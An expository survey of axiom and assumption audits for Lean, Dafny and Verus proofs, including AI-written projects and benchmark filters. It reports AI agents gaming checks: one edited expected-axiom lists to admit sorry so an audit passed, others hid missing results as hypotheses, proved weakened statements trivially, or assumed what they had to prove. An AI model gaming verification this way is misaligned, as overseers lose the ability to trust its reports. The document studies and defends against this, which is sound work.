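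An independent replay can confirm that the checkers are sound and the coverage is complete, but not that the checkers returned true. For that, a reader has to trust Lean's compiler and runtime, a C compiler and an arithmetic library. Tomar discarded nearly all of the certificates, which totaled about 13 terabytes, after checking them. As a partial test, Tomar selected 744 batches and re-ran 382, mostly the smaller ones, in Lean's interpreter, which bypasses the C compiler but is 45 to 200 times slower. All 382 gave identical results.

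Tomar also found that compiled checks can go wrong without a compiler bug. Lean looks up compiled functions by name and doesn't verify that the library containing them was compiled from the current definitions. Suppose an old version of a checker returned true for some input and the corrected version returns false. If the old library is still on the machine, `native_decide` runs the old code and adds an axiom that the new definition returns true. The kernel can then evaluate the new definition to false, which contradicts the axiom. With a toy checker and a stale library, Tomar obtained a proof of False that Lean accepted. For the real proof, each batch therefore records cryptographic hashes of the library and checker modules it used, and the script that assembles the final proof rejects any batch whose hashes don't match the intended build.

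### The same theorem without compiled code

The kernel does every check in Tomar's second proof. One enumeration in the first proof had about 738 billion nodes, which was too many for the kernel. Tomar replaced it with a new lemma, which has a short proof, and two enumerations totaling a tenth of its size. The kernel-only proof took about 530,000 vCPU-hours, only 11% more than the first, and its report lists just the three standard axioms. Tomar confirmed that list with a separate tally of the axioms the kernel had recorded for each module, including private parts that other modules can't see.

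Re-checking the proof is still difficult. It consists of 14.2 million modules, and Tomar deleted their private data, which contains the certificates, after the build. Anyone who wants to replay the whole proof must first regenerate that data. Tomar kept a random sample from part of the proof. Of the 9,165 sampled parts that the final theorem uses, 5,912 passed a replay, and the other 3,253 could not be replayed because they needed deleted material. Until someone regenerates the rest, readers depend on Tomar's record that the kernel accepted it. But they no longer have to trust the compiler, and a complete replay is now possible in principle.

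### An inequality with 1,215 native axioms

*Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses native evaluation on a much smaller scale. It proves that for any eleven positive numbers x₀, …, x₁₀, the sum of the fractions (xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁)/(xᵢ₊₁ + xᵢ₊₂) is never negative. The indices wrap around, so x₀ follows x₁₀.

Clearing the denominators turns this into a question about the sign of a polynomial, which the proof reduces to two simpler ones. For each, it multiplies a polynomial by a positive factor and writes the result as a sum of terms that cannot be negative. These terms contain expressions of the form vᵀQv, where Q is a symmetric matrix, so the proof must show that vᵀQv is never negative. To do this, it scales Q to an integer matrix A and supplies another integer matrix R. If every diagonal entry of RARᵀ is larger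 than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, vᵀQv is positive for every nonzero v. The proof requires checking 606 such matrices and comparing about 40,000 polynomial coefficients, all in integer arithmetic.

An AI system, FL-Prover, developed the Lean version, whose axiom audit lists the three standard axioms and 1,215 native ones, with no `sorryAx`. The number of native axioms mostly reflects how the formalization divides up the calculations, so a proof with 1,215 of them is not necessarily riskier than a proof with one.

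Guo and colleagues, unlike Tomar, published the complete certificates. Two Python programs check them with exact arithmetic in less than nine seconds total. A reader who distrusts Lean's compiler can therefore repeat the calculations without it, though the Python programs do not establish that the 1,215 Lean axioms state exactly the same facts. The audit used existing compiled files. The project's records include a successful full build, but nobody had rebuilt the published repository from scratch when the paper appeared. Such a rebuild seems worth doing, given Tomar's stale library.

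### Whether to accept such proofs

Mathlib does not accept `native_decide` because, according to its *Linter against deprecated syntax*, the tactic trusts the whole compiler and can probably be used to prove False. Trail of Bits and Tomar have since done so. The refusal makes sense for a shared library, where a false axiom in one file could affect any theorem that builds on it. Mathlib also loses little by it, since most of its proofs need no heavy calculation. Kevin Buzzard, who was leading a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, said in Meiburg's *idea* (2025) that refusing native evaluation there was "very cheap for me" because the proof is conceptual.

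Giving up compiled computation would be harder for other tools, such as `bv_decide`. Böving said that it turns practical problems into circuits with anywhere from hundreds to millions of nodes and needs large hash tables to process them, which the kernel handles badly. As a compromise, Meiburg suggested a version of `native_decide` that would reject substituted code, but Eric Wieser pointed out that even adding natural numbers depends on such code. Formally verifying the compiler would be a more complete solution, but Voss guessed that it might take tens of millions of dollars of labour.

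Rute proposed using native evaluation as a first approximation and replacing it later with something more trustworthy. With the rank-23 theorem, for example, the compiled proof gave strong evidence, and a better mathematical argument then made the calculation feasible for the kernel. So when people say that no kernel can finish a computation, this is often true only of one particular proof. Without a better argument, a compiled check is still useful if its checker has a soundness proof and other people can repeat the calculation. But for an unreviewed proof from an AI system, it is safer to reject native axioms by default, because the system that wrote the proof also chose the code that runs.

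## Axiom checks inside AI-written projects

Running `#print axioms` once on the finished theorem is enough for a small proof. A large project may go through thousands of changes before it is finished, and AI agents may write all of them. Such projects often run the axiom check in continuous integration, a set of tests that run automatically on each proposed change and can block it. However, the tests are files in the same repository, so the agents can often edit them too.

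### The MIP* = RE project

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean proof of 126,367 lines, all written by AI agents. Its main theorem took 63 days. The theorem MIP* = RE implies that a referee can confirm any "yes" answer a computer could find by unlimited search, by questioning two provers who share quantum entanglement but cannot communicate. The agents formalized a part of its proof that concerns a test of whether the provers' answers come from a low-degree polynomial. This part shows that provers who usually pass the test must behave almost as if they had picked the polynomial before hearing the questions. A gap in the analysis of an earlier version of this test had affected the original proof of MIP* = RE.

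Each agent works on a branch, its own copy of the project, and submits its changes for review. The axiom audit is a Lean file that runs as part of the build. It calls `collectAxioms` on selected theorems and stops the build if the result differs from an expected list. The finished project has 68 assertions that a theorem uses only the three standard axioms, and 228 weaker ones that a theorem does not depend on `sorryAx`. The weaker assertions would allow a custom axiom, but a separate script rejects any `axiom` command in the source.

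The project added this audit in April 2026, after a theorem that depended on a `sorry` had reached the main branch. It also checks for other kinds of shortcut. One script searches for hypotheses that resemble a theorem's conclusion, and another for names that suggest unfinished work. Maintainers require a reason for each new helper structure. Other scripts compare the Lean code with the blueprint, a document that links each claim in the original paper to its Lean version, and AI reviewers compare each change with the paper.

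### An agent relaxes the list

On 20 May the theorem `selfImprovement` depended on a lemma that still contained a `sorry`. The project already had an open task for this gap, but the audit failed because the theorem's list of expected axioms included only the standard ones. During an automated repair session, an agent added `sorry` to the lists for `selfImprovement` and a related theorem so that the check would pass.

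An audit found the edit fourteen minutes later. The next repair restored both lists and added a proof of the missing lemma, which removed the dependence on `sorryAx`. The change was merged into the main branch later that day, after this repair, so the relaxed lists never reached it. Lu and colleagues found no other case of an agent loosening the lists.

An expected list is supposed to state what the project allows, but the edited list stated what `selfImprovement` currently used, which included an unfinished lemma. If an agent may update the list whenever it differs from what a theorem uses, the audit can't block anything. The audit also could not have caught this edit, because it was comparing the theorem with the edited list.

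The project had already solved this problem for its AI reviewers' instructions, but not for the expected lists. The instructions come from the protected main branch, not the branch under review, so an agent cannot weaken the criteria for its own work.

### Premises written as hypotheses

Lean's axiom report does not include a theorem's hypotheses, so an agent can remove a `sorry` by assuming the missing result instead. In April, an early version of the main theorem took as input a structure called `MainFormalBridgePackage`, which had the theorem's own conclusion as one of its fields. The earlier theorem `flt` used the same trick, but without bundling the assumption into a structure. When the project removed the structure, a `sorry` reappeared in its place.

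The number of `sorry` placeholders was therefore a poor measure of progress. On 29 April only the main theorem still had one, but 114 of the 283 declarations tracked by the blueprint were unfinished. In May the number of placeholders rose to ten as agents restored the original statements. One lemma had assumed an inequality between matrices that is false in general.

The two scripts that read theorem statements address this problem. Lu and colleagues later ran the final versions on 23 older snapshots of the project. The script that compares hypotheses with conclusions found a match in only one snapshot, from April, where a hypothesis shared all 11 of the conclusion's significant words. The other script, which searches for names such as "Bridge", "Package" and "Assumptions", found 63 suspicious declarations in the 6 May snapshot and none from 11 May onward, the day it began to block changes.

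A lemma behind some of these declarations remained unproved until 19 May, so the drop does not mean that agents had proved 63 missing results in a few days. The script also depends on honest naming, since it could miss the same assumption if an agent gave it a harmless name.

Other shortcuts need neither an axiom nor a hypothesis. One lemma in the paper takes a quantum measurement and produces projections close to it. The first Lean version left out the closeness requirement, and an agent proved it with a 1×1 matrix on an unrelated space. An automated reviewer noticed this before the change was merged but did not block the merge. Elsewhere, the paper equates two expressions for an operator. An agent had defined one as the other, which made the equation true by definition, and this went unnoticed for 29 days.

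Researchers can also use hypotheses deliberately and openly to mark the limits of a project. Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026), in *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*, formalize results about how people choose between lotteries. One result states that preferences satisfy certain conditions exactly when they follow average utility. The Lean proof covers the easy direction and takes the hard one as a hypothesis, `AverageUtilityHardDirection`. Its axiom report lists only the standard axioms, so someone who reads only "kernel-clean" could easily overlook the hypothesis.

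### Checking a whole library

The axiom audit in Baek's library of proofs about Ethereum programs covers every constant in the library, so it includes new theorems automatically and nobody has to maintain a list of theorems to check. A script starts from these 102,116 constants, follows their references through 128,938 constants, and fails if it reaches any axiom outside the standard three. The run takes less than seven minutes. Baek does not rely on `#print axioms` for the audit because it can miss axioms behind imported inductive types.

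Three proofs in the library use `bv_decide`, which can add native axioms. The walk also showed that it added none there, which a text search could not have established. The walk covers only what the library contains or uses. It does not reach a separate module with a proof that Baek's model of the SHA-256 hash function matches the official standard, and no automatic check covers that proof's axioms.

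This design suits a finished library better than one under construction. For most of the MIP* = RE project, a check that banned `sorry` everywhere would have rejected every change, including those that replaced a hidden assumption with an explicit `sorry`.

An axiom check cannot detect whether an agent has weakened a theorem, so Baek also keeps exact copies of 758 statements in a separate file. If an agent weakens one of these theorems, the check against its copy fails. The copies don't show that the original statement was the right one.

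### When the proof is too expensive to rebuild

A number is powerful if it is divisible by the square of each of its prime factors, as 8 and 9 are. The Erdős–Mollin–Walsh conjecture states that no three consecutive numbers are all powerful. In *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh Conjecture below 10^14*, Mian and Siddique (2026) proved this up to 10¹⁴ with help from Claude.

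They first show that any such triple must begin and end with odd powerful numbers. Their proof then splits the range into intervals. For each interval, Lean's kernel evaluates a certificate, a check that finds every pair of odd powerful numbers that differ by 2. The range contains only seven such pairs, including 25 and 27, and the number in the middle is never powerful.

On every update, continuous integration checks the axioms of 61 named theorems, then those of all 260 theorems in the library in case one was left off the list. It rejects `sorryAx`, native axioms and anything else outside the standard three. But it does not rebuild the 3,524 certificates, which include 320 for an earlier bound of 10¹², because that takes about 46 CPU-hours, more than free services allow.

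The routine build therefore stops at a conditional theorem: if all the certificates for a bound succeed, the conjecture holds up to that bound. Because the theorem assumes that the certificates succeed, its axiom report would be clean even if nobody had ever run them. For the full theorem, continuous integration checks only a saved axiom report from an earlier build on a larger machine.

To keep these records valid, Mian and Siddique froze the source files behind them, leaving two known mistakes in the comments uncorrected. This is a reasonable compromise, but a saved report is weaker evidence than a fresh build. In one case in their log, a script had filtered its output in a way that made a failed check look like a success. They found and fixed the problem, and anyone with enough computing time can repeat the full build.

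### Auditing every accepted proof

The axiom check matters even more when an AI system searches for whatever Lean accepts. Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, built such a search. A model proposes four possible next steps of a proof in plain English, then writes several complete Lean proofs for each. A step's score is the share of its proofs that compile and pass a check for `sorry`, plus a rating from 0 to 1 by the model acting as a critic. To choose which step n to develop next, the search maximizes

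Q(n) + √2 · √(ln N(parent) / N(n)),

where Q is a step's average score and N is the number of visits. The formula favours steps that have scored well or that the search has rarely tried. After four rounds there are 16 steps, so two proofs for each make 32 attempts per problem, and eight make 128. The model never sees Lean's error messages, only the effect of the scores on the search.

Bodla and Yang compared this with sampling the same number of proofs directly, using three prover models on four benchmarks. They then added `#print axioms` to every accepted proof and compiled it again. The results for the 659 problems of PutnamBench were:

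| Model | Method | Attempts per problem | Problems solved before audit | Removed for `sorryAx` | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | Sampling | 32 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
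| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | Sampling | 128 | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | Search | 32 | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | Search | 128 | 36 | 0 | 36 |

The third model, Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, had no accepted proof that depended on `sorryAx` on any benchmark. DeepSeek's model had none outside PutnamBench.

With search and 128 attempts, DeepSeek's model led Goedel's by 44 problems to 36 before the audit but trailed by 25 to 36 after it. The audit does not show that search encourages cheating. At 128 attempts, it removed about 43% of the solutions found by search and 44% of those found by sampling. At 32 attempts the shares were 41% and 31%, but the counts are small and come from a single run.

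One of the rejected proofs is for the theorem that a power tower of n twos and a power tower of n − 1 twos leave the same remainder when divided by n. The proof is written as an induction, and its main step tries several tactics before falling back on `apply?`, which closed the goal with a `sorry`. The word appears nowhere in the model's text, so the text search missed it, but the axiom report listed `sorryAx`. When Bodla and Yang removed `apply?`, the proof no longer compiled.

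This failure came from relying on the text search. They attribute it to the Lean 4.9.0 bug that had affected DeepSeek's published proofs, but they used Lean 4.15.0, and the old bug left no theorem behind. Here the theorem existed, and Lean correctly listed its axioms. The audit also ran only after the proof search had finished, so the faulty proofs had already earned rewards. Including the axiom check in the score would have prevented that.

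### Who should control the expected list

An agent that submits a proof should not be able to change the standard for accepting it. The simplest rule is to take the list of allowed axioms from the protected main branch, as the MIP* = RE project did with its review instructions, and to require a person to approve any change to it. The same rule should cover the selection of theorems to audit and the script that runs the audit, because removing a theorem from the selection has the same effect as allowing it another axiom. The project can mark a theorem as unfinished without adding `sorryAx` to the list.

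In Baek's project, only the human author may make certain decisions, including the wording of published claims and any change to the version of the Ethereum model that the proofs use. But the agents also commit changes under the author's identity, so the commit history alone does not show who made a decision. A repository can enforce a human veto only if the agents don't have access to the account with veto power.

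It is better to check the finished theorem from outside the project. In July 2026, Lu and colleagues exported the main statement and all the project definitions it uses to a separate file. Lean's comparator tool then confirmed that the library proves this statement without additional axioms, regardless of which axioms the project's own lists allow. The script that generates the file from the library would also copy any mistake in the statement. A co-author of the original paper had therefore checked the theorem by hand and, with the project team, traced its definitions down to Lean's basic notions.

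## Assumption reports in Dafny and Verus

Dafny and Verus produce no proof term, so an assumption report for them lists the places in the source code where someone told the verifier to assume something.

### What `dafny audit` lists

In Dafny, a `requires` clause states what a method's callers must guarantee, and an `ensures` clause states what the method guarantees in return. Dafny normally checks the method's body against both, but the language has many ways to skip the check. Dafny's announcement of version 4.0 (2023) introduced a command that finds them, `dafny audit`. Dafny's reference manual still describes the command as under development and lists eight kinds of code that it reports:

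| Code | What Dafny takes for granted |
|---|---|
| Declaration marked `{:axiom}` | Its specification, typically that of a lemma with no proof |
| Declaration marked `{:verify false}` | That the body meets the specification |
| Declaration marked `{:extern}` with a `requires` or `ensures` clause | That code in another language keeps to the contract |
| `assume` statement | The stated condition, from that line on |
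| Method marked `decreases *` | Nothing, but the method may never finish |
| `forall` statement without a body | Its conclusion |
| Loop without a body | Its invariants, in the code after the loop |
| Declaration with an `ensures` clause but no body | The `ensures` clause |

A method that never finishes can't make a proof unsound, because an `ensures` clause only describes what is true when the method returns. The audit still includes these methods because programmers should know about them.

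The `{:axiom}` mark records that an assumption is intentional but does not prove the assumption. Dafny trusts a lemma without a body whether or not it has the mark, and the audit lists the lemma in both cases. However, a method that contains an `assume` statement won't compile unless the statement has the mark, and Dafny warns about assumptions that lack it. According to Dafny's *Release Notes*, since version 4.5.0 any warning makes Dafny return a failure code and withhold the executable, unless the user passes `--allow-warnings`.

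The warning helps people who forget about an unfinished proof. It is little protection against an AI system trying to get a successful exit code, because the system can add the mark itself and the warning goes away. Someone therefore has to run the audit, which still lists the assumption.

### A Dafny program with three assumptions

The following file contains three methods with bodies, an external method and a lemma:

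```
method {:extern} ReadSpeed() returns (v: int)
  ensures 0 <= v <= 300

lemma {:axiom} SquareBound(v: int)
  requires 0 <= v <= 300
  ensures v * v <= 90000

method SpeedSquared() returns (e: int)
  ensures e <= 90000
{
  var v := ReadSpeed();
  SquareBound(v);
  e := v * v;
}

method Half(n: int) returns (h: int)
  ensures 2 * h == n
{
  assume {:axiom} n % 2 == 0;
  h := n / 2;
}

method Double(n: int) returns (d: int)
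  ensures d == 2 * n
{
  d := n + n;
}
```

Dafny can prove every `ensures` clause of the methods with bodies. The audit reports three declarations, shown here in shortened form with the manual's advice for each:

| Declaration | Reason | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| `ReadSpeed` | External code with an `ensures` clause | Test the external code |
| `SquareBound` | Marked `{:axiom}` | Provide a proof |
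| `Half` | Contains an `assume` statement | Change `assume` to `assert` and prove it, or to `expect` and check it at run time |

The lemma is true, since 300² is 90,000, and a proof would be easy to add. The assumption in `Half` is false for odd numbers. For example, `Half(3)` returns 1, but Dafny has accepted that twice the result is 3. The audit lists the true assumption and the false one in the same way, as Lean's axiom report would. The best repair for `Half` is probably to move the condition into a `requires` clause, so that callers must prove their number is even.

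Dafny can't prove anything about the code behind `ReadSpeed`, but it can check what the code returns. With the experimental option `--test-assumptions Externs`, the compiler inserts a check that fails if `ReadSpeed` returns 400. Since version 4.7.0, normal verification also warns about external declarations with `ensures` clauses. Previously, only the audit did. The option `--allow-external-contracts` turns that warning off.

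### Comparing a new report with an old one

By default, the audit prints its findings as warnings. It can also save them as plain text, an HTML page, a Markdown table or a Markdown document in the style of an internet standard. The option `--compare-report` makes Dafny compare the current findings with a saved report and fail if they differ:

```
dafny audit --report-file:audit.md speed.dfy
dafny audit --report-file:audit.md --compare-report speed.dfy
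```

The first command saves the three findings. If someone later adds a fourth assumption, the second command returns exit code 2. Without the comparison, the exit code is 0 however many assumptions the audit finds, so a continuous integration script that only checks the exit code of `dafny audit` won't block new assumptions.

The saved report, `audit.md`, is an expected list like those in the MIP* = RE project, so agents should not be able to overwrite it. The comparison also fails when someone replaces an assumption with a proof, so the file needs regular updates.

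A program can pass `dafny audit` without verifying, because the command parses and type-checks the files but doesn't attempt any proofs. A project also needs `dafny verify`, which by default verifies only the files named on the command line and trusts the files they include. The audit's eight kinds of assumption don't include a method whose body was never verified. Under the manual's definition, a program is therefore verified only if Dafny has checked every method in every file, with consistent options and no unproven assumptions.

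### Trusted constructs in Verus

Verus has similar ways to skip a proof. `assume(P)` makes it accept the condition `P` from that line on. `admit()` works like `assume(false)`, after which Verus accepts anything, so `admit()` is the closest equivalent of Lean's `sorry`. The keyword `axiom` declares a result without a proof.

For code that Verus can't or shouldn't check, there are two further constructs. Verus' *Calling unverified code from verified code* explains that the attribute `external_body` makes Verus read a function's specification but skip its body. Verus' *assume_specification* describes a directive that does the same for a function Verus would otherwise know nothing about, such as one from another library. A Verus version of the speed program might contain:

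```
#[verifier::external_body]
fn read_speed() -> (v: u64)
    ensures v <= 300,
{
    sensor::read()
}

#[verifier::external]
fn hour() -> u64 {
    clock::current_hour()
}

assume_specification[ hour ]() -> (h: u64)
    ensures h < 24;

fn half(n: u64) -> (h: u64)
    ensures 2 * h == n,
{
    assume(n % 2 == 0);
    n / 2
}
```

A report on this code would have three entries:

| Function | Construct | What Verus assumes |
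|---|---|---|
| `read_speed` | `external_body` | The result is at most 300 |
| `hour` | `assume_specification` | The result is less than 24 |
| `half` | `assume` | n is even |

The attribute `external` on `hour` doesn't need its own entry, because it makes Verus ignore the function and so adds no specification that could be false. The assumption comes from the directive below it. A directive like this can be in a different module or library from the function it describes, so a reviewer who reads only the function could miss it.

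Verus's guide to proof writing with AI recommends finding these places in an AI-written proof by comparing the model's output with the original file and searching the added text for `assume`, `admit`, `external_body` and `axiom`. The search would find all three entries above, because `assume_specification` contains the word `assume`. It would also flag a harmless comment that contains one of these words. It can't detect whether the model weakened an `ensures` clause or changed the program itself, and the guide notes that checking for these changes precisely requires a parser.

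Verus also has an option, `--no-cheating`, that makes it report an error when it meets one of these constructs instead of trusting it. The option suits a self-contained proof exercise but is less useful for a whole system, which has to call the operating system or other unverified code somewhere. Older versions of Dafny had a similarly named option, `/noCheating:1`, which instead treated all assumptions as assertions, according to the old manual page at linuxmanpag.es. In the Dafny program above, this would have exposed the mistake in `Half`, because Dafny can't prove that every number is even.

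For larger systems, the Verus project has a line-count tool that sorts source code into categories such as trusted code, specifications, proofs and executable code. The number of trusted lines shows how much a reviewer has to read, but it is a poor measure of risk. A single `assume(false)` can make a whole function's proof meaningless, while a long `external_body` function that only writes log messages may have no postcondition that any proof uses.

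Some trusted code is unavoidable. HAMR, a toolchain for embedded systems, marks logging helpers and the layer that connects Rust to other languages as `external_body`. In its documentation, *How GUMBO Contracts are Translated to Verus Contracts* notes that only testing exercises this code.

### A list of places and a list of dependencies

Suppose someone wants to use only `Double` from the Dafny program. The audit of the file lists three assumptions, none of which concerns `Double`. Lean's axiom report would show directly which assumptions `Double` depends on. If the same program were written in Lean with an axiom for each assumption, the report would be empty for `Double` and would list one custom axiom for `Half` and two for `SpeedSquared`.

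A reader can recover some of this from the audit by following calls. Dafny verifies each method using only the specifications of the methods it calls, so `SpeedSquared` depends on the specifications of `ReadSpeed` and `SquareBound`, and on whatever those depend on. Following calls is tedious in a large program, and it can include unnecessary assumptions, because a method may call a lemma that its proof doesn't need. Lean's report can also include axioms that the theorem could be proved without.

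A whole-program audit covers methods that nobody thought to ask about. In Lean, the same coverage requires a library-wide check like Baek's.

Dafny has a separate analysis that does look at individual proofs. Dafny's introduction to proof dependencies (2023) explains how it works. To prove a goal G from assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ, Dafny asks the SMT solver whether

A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ ∧ ¬G

can be true. If the solver finds that it can't, G follows from the assumptions. The solver can also return a smaller set of these conditions that already contradict each other, called an unsatisfiable core. Any assumption outside the core was unnecessary for this proof. If ¬G is outside the core, the assumptions contradict each other without any help from the goal, and they would have proved any other goal too.

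In Dafny's example, a method `Find` without a body is specified to return an index strictly between `start` and `end`. A caller passes 0 and 1, but no whole number lies strictly between them, so after the call Dafny can prove a false statement about the contents of a list. The mistake is easy to overlook because the specification is reasonable for most values of `start` and `end`. `dafny audit` would list `Find` as a declaration with no body, as it would a correct one. With `--warn-contradictory-assumptions`, Dafny warns at the caller that the proof relied on a contradiction. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (2025) uses a version of the same example to explain this kind of analysis.

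The analysis added about 30% to verification time in the Dafny experiments. It can miss contradictions because the solver doesn't always return the smallest possible core. It also works on one proof at a time, so it can show that `SpeedSquared` used the postcondition of `ReadSpeed`, but not which assumptions that postcondition depends on.

Dafny's audit and Lean's axiom report both miss some assumptions. A method with the clause `requires false` verifies with any postcondition, and the audit doesn't list the clause, just as Lean's report doesn't list a theorem's hypotheses. Verified callers would have to prove `false` before calling the method, but if only unverified code calls it, nothing checks the clause. The contradiction warning should catch this case, but it wouldn't catch a `requires` clause that is merely too strong, such as one that limits a sorting method to lists of length one.

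No list of assumptions includes bugs in the verifier either. Dafny's *Releases* page records four soundness fixes in version 4.9.1 alone. One of them concerned properties that Dafny had wrongly assumed about an object whose constructor was still running.

### Filters for AI-written code

In a benchmark, the model is supposed to supply the missing proof, so any new assumption counts as cheating. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models formal specifications and asked for both the program and its proof. A script searches each answer for known ways to bypass the proof, and then Dafny, Verus or Lean checks the complete file. An answer counts only if it passes both checks. Otherwise the model receives the error messages and tries again, usually for up to five attempts in total.

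At least one of the nine models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. These figures exclude answers that the filter rejected. The benchmark also restricts models to filling in marked gaps in a template, so they can't replace an `ensures` clause with `ensures true`. Bursuc and colleagues had also anticipated that a model might open a comment in one gap and close it in the next, commenting out the specification between them, but no model did this.

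They then read five successful answers for each language and problem source. They found no further cheating, but about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. Some models gave trivial programs that met a weak specification without solving the intended problem. An assumption filter would not flag such an answer.

The filter in *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025), a Dafny version of the miniF2F mathematics problems, also compares specifications. An answer must leave the `requires` clauses unchanged and keep all the original `ensures` clauses, though it may add more. The filter rejects `{:axiom}`, `assume` and any warning in the problem file, but permits axioms in the benchmark's own library, which the model doesn't write. *MINIF2F-DAFNY* reports that weak evaluation scripts in DafnyBench, an earlier collection of 782 verification tasks, had accepted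 answers that changed specifications or added unsound axioms.

*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) gives a Verus example in which a model assumed what it was asked to prove. The function takes a list and a threshold, and should return true exactly when every number in the list is below the threshold. The code loops through the list and returns false if it finds a number that is too large. A proof needs a loop invariant stating that all the numbers checked so far are below the threshold. The model left out the invariant and, after the loop, assumed that every number in the list is below the threshold. The assumption is true at that point, but the model did not prove it.

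The filter looks for assumptions in the model's answer that are not in the original file. Banning the word `assume` would be simpler but would reject every answer to a task whose original code legitimately relies on an assumption. A separate check compares the specifications by parsing both files and hashing their syntax trees.

### Programs with almost nothing to prove

A model doesn't need to add an assumption if the program has no postconditions to prove. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier method in which a language model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler translates it into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, with ten attempts at each. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postconditions (`ensures` clauses).

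The method's prompt explains much of this. Its example has a method without an `ensures` clause and a few tests written as `expect` statements. During verification, Dafny assumes that an `expect` statement holds, and the compiled program checks it at run time. Dafny's acceptance therefore showed little beyond the programs being well formed, finishing, and avoiding errors such as reading past the end of an array. The evidence that most of them worked came from the standard tests, which 92.6% of all attempts passed, rather than from the proofs.

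`dafny audit` would not reveal the problem. It reports a missing body only if the declaration has an `ensures` clause, and it doesn't report `expect` statements, which the manual recommends as a replacement for `assume`.

Vempaty and colleagues propose an additional filter for systems that keep the specification in a separate file. It requires at least one `ensures` clause to mention a predicate or function defined in that file. Only 1.9% of the accepted HumanEval programs passed, and 2.7% and 2.3% passed on two other sets of Python problems.

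These low figures somewhat overstate the problem, because the filter checks for predicate names rather than what a clause means. It would reject `Double` above, whose clause `d == 2 * n` is a complete specification but mentions no predicate, and would accept a clause that uses a predicate defined as always true. It also doesn't look for `{:axiom}`, so it has to run alongside an assumption filter. The share of programs with no `ensures` clause is better evidence of how little Dafny had to prove.

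*AxDafny* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes verified Dafny programs and combines several of these checks. According to Vempaty and colleagues, the agent rejects programs with missing or trivially true `ensures` clauses or with bypasses such as `{:axiom}`, and uses a language model to look for other kinds of cheating.

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, VCG, which requires every component to pass the name filter and translates the finished program into Rust. On one benchmark, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On another, of competition problems, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. Some of these failures could come from errors in the translation or the tests, and others from specifications that miss part of the task.

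For the competition problems, 1,316 programs passed the tests and were verified by Dafny, and their specifications were then checked. One check turns the `ensures` clauses into a program and runs it on correct and incorrect outputs, to see whether it accepts the correct ones and rejects the others. Only 535 of the 1,316 programs (41%) passed all the checks.

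## Re-checking the solver behind Dafny and Verus

A clean assumption report for a Dafny or Verus program does not rule out bugs in the verifier, which consists of several translations and an SMT solver, usually Z3.

### From a program to a formula

The following Dafny method returns the larger of two numbers. To keep the example short, its specification requires only that the result be at least `a`.

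```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= a
{
  if a < b { m := b; } else { m := a; }
}
```

Dafny translates the method into Boogie, a simpler language designed for verification. The Boogie tool then generates a formula, called the verification condition, which should be true only if the method meets its specification. Z3 receives the negation of this formula and searches for values of a, b and m such that m = b if a < b, m = a otherwise, and m ≥ a is false. If Z3 returns "unsat", meaning that no such values exist, Dafny accepts the method.

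Verus works in a similar way, but uses its own intermediate languages, VIR and AIR, instead of Boogie. Real queries are much longer. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a short Verus function that finds an upper bound for a list. One of the function's queries has about 6,000 lines because Verus adds many axioms about vectors and other standard constructs.

The user has to trust every link in this chain:

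| Link | Dafny | Verus | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front end | Dafny to Boogie | Rust to VIR to AIR | The translated program differs from the original |
| Formula generation | Boogie to formula | AIR to formula | The formula leaves out a case in which the program fails |
| Solver | Z3 | Z3 | Z3 answers "unsat" although a failing case exists |
| Compiler | Dafny to C# or another language | Rust compiler | The executable behaves differently from the verified source |

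### A certificate for the example

Anyone can check a failing case that a solver prints, but an "unsat" answer needs a certificate.

For `Max`, let p stand for a < b, q for m = b, r for m = a and s for m ≥ a. The solver works with clauses, which are lists of alternatives of which at least one must be true:

```
1.  ¬p ∨ q         if a < b, then m = b
2.  p ∨ r          otherwise, m = a
3.  ¬s             m ≥ a is false
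4.  ¬p ∨ ¬q ∨ s    a < b and m = b imply m ≥ a
5.  ¬r ∨ s         m = a implies m ≥ a
```

Clauses 1 to 3 come from the program. Clauses 4 and 5 are facts about numbers that the solver adds. In LRAT, a certificate format for SAT solvers, which handle only true-or-false variables, a single line then completes the proof:

```
6 0 3 5 2 1 4 0
```

The 6 is the number of a new clause. The 0 after it ends that clause's list of alternatives, and the list is empty, so the line records a claimed contradiction. The other numbers list the earlier clauses in the order the checker uses them. Clause 3 makes s false, so r is false by clause 5, p is true by clause 2 and q is true by clause 1. All the alternatives in clause 4 are now false, which is the contradiction. The checker never has to search, so it can be a small program. Longer certificates first derive intermediate clauses that later lines can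 use.

LRAT can't justify clauses 4 and 5 because they depend on what < and = mean, so an SMT certificate needs extra rules for them. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) uses a format that gives a multiplier for each inequality. If clause 4 were false, then a < b, b = m and m < a would all hold. Adding these three with every multiplier equal to 1 gives a + b + m < b + m + a, which is impossible.

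### Which solvers produce certificates

SAT solvers routinely produce certificates. The SAT competition has required them for "unsat" answers since 2013, according to *Pragmatics of Formally Verified Yet Efficient Static Analysis* (2024), and formally verified checkers can process them in about the time it takes to solve the problem.
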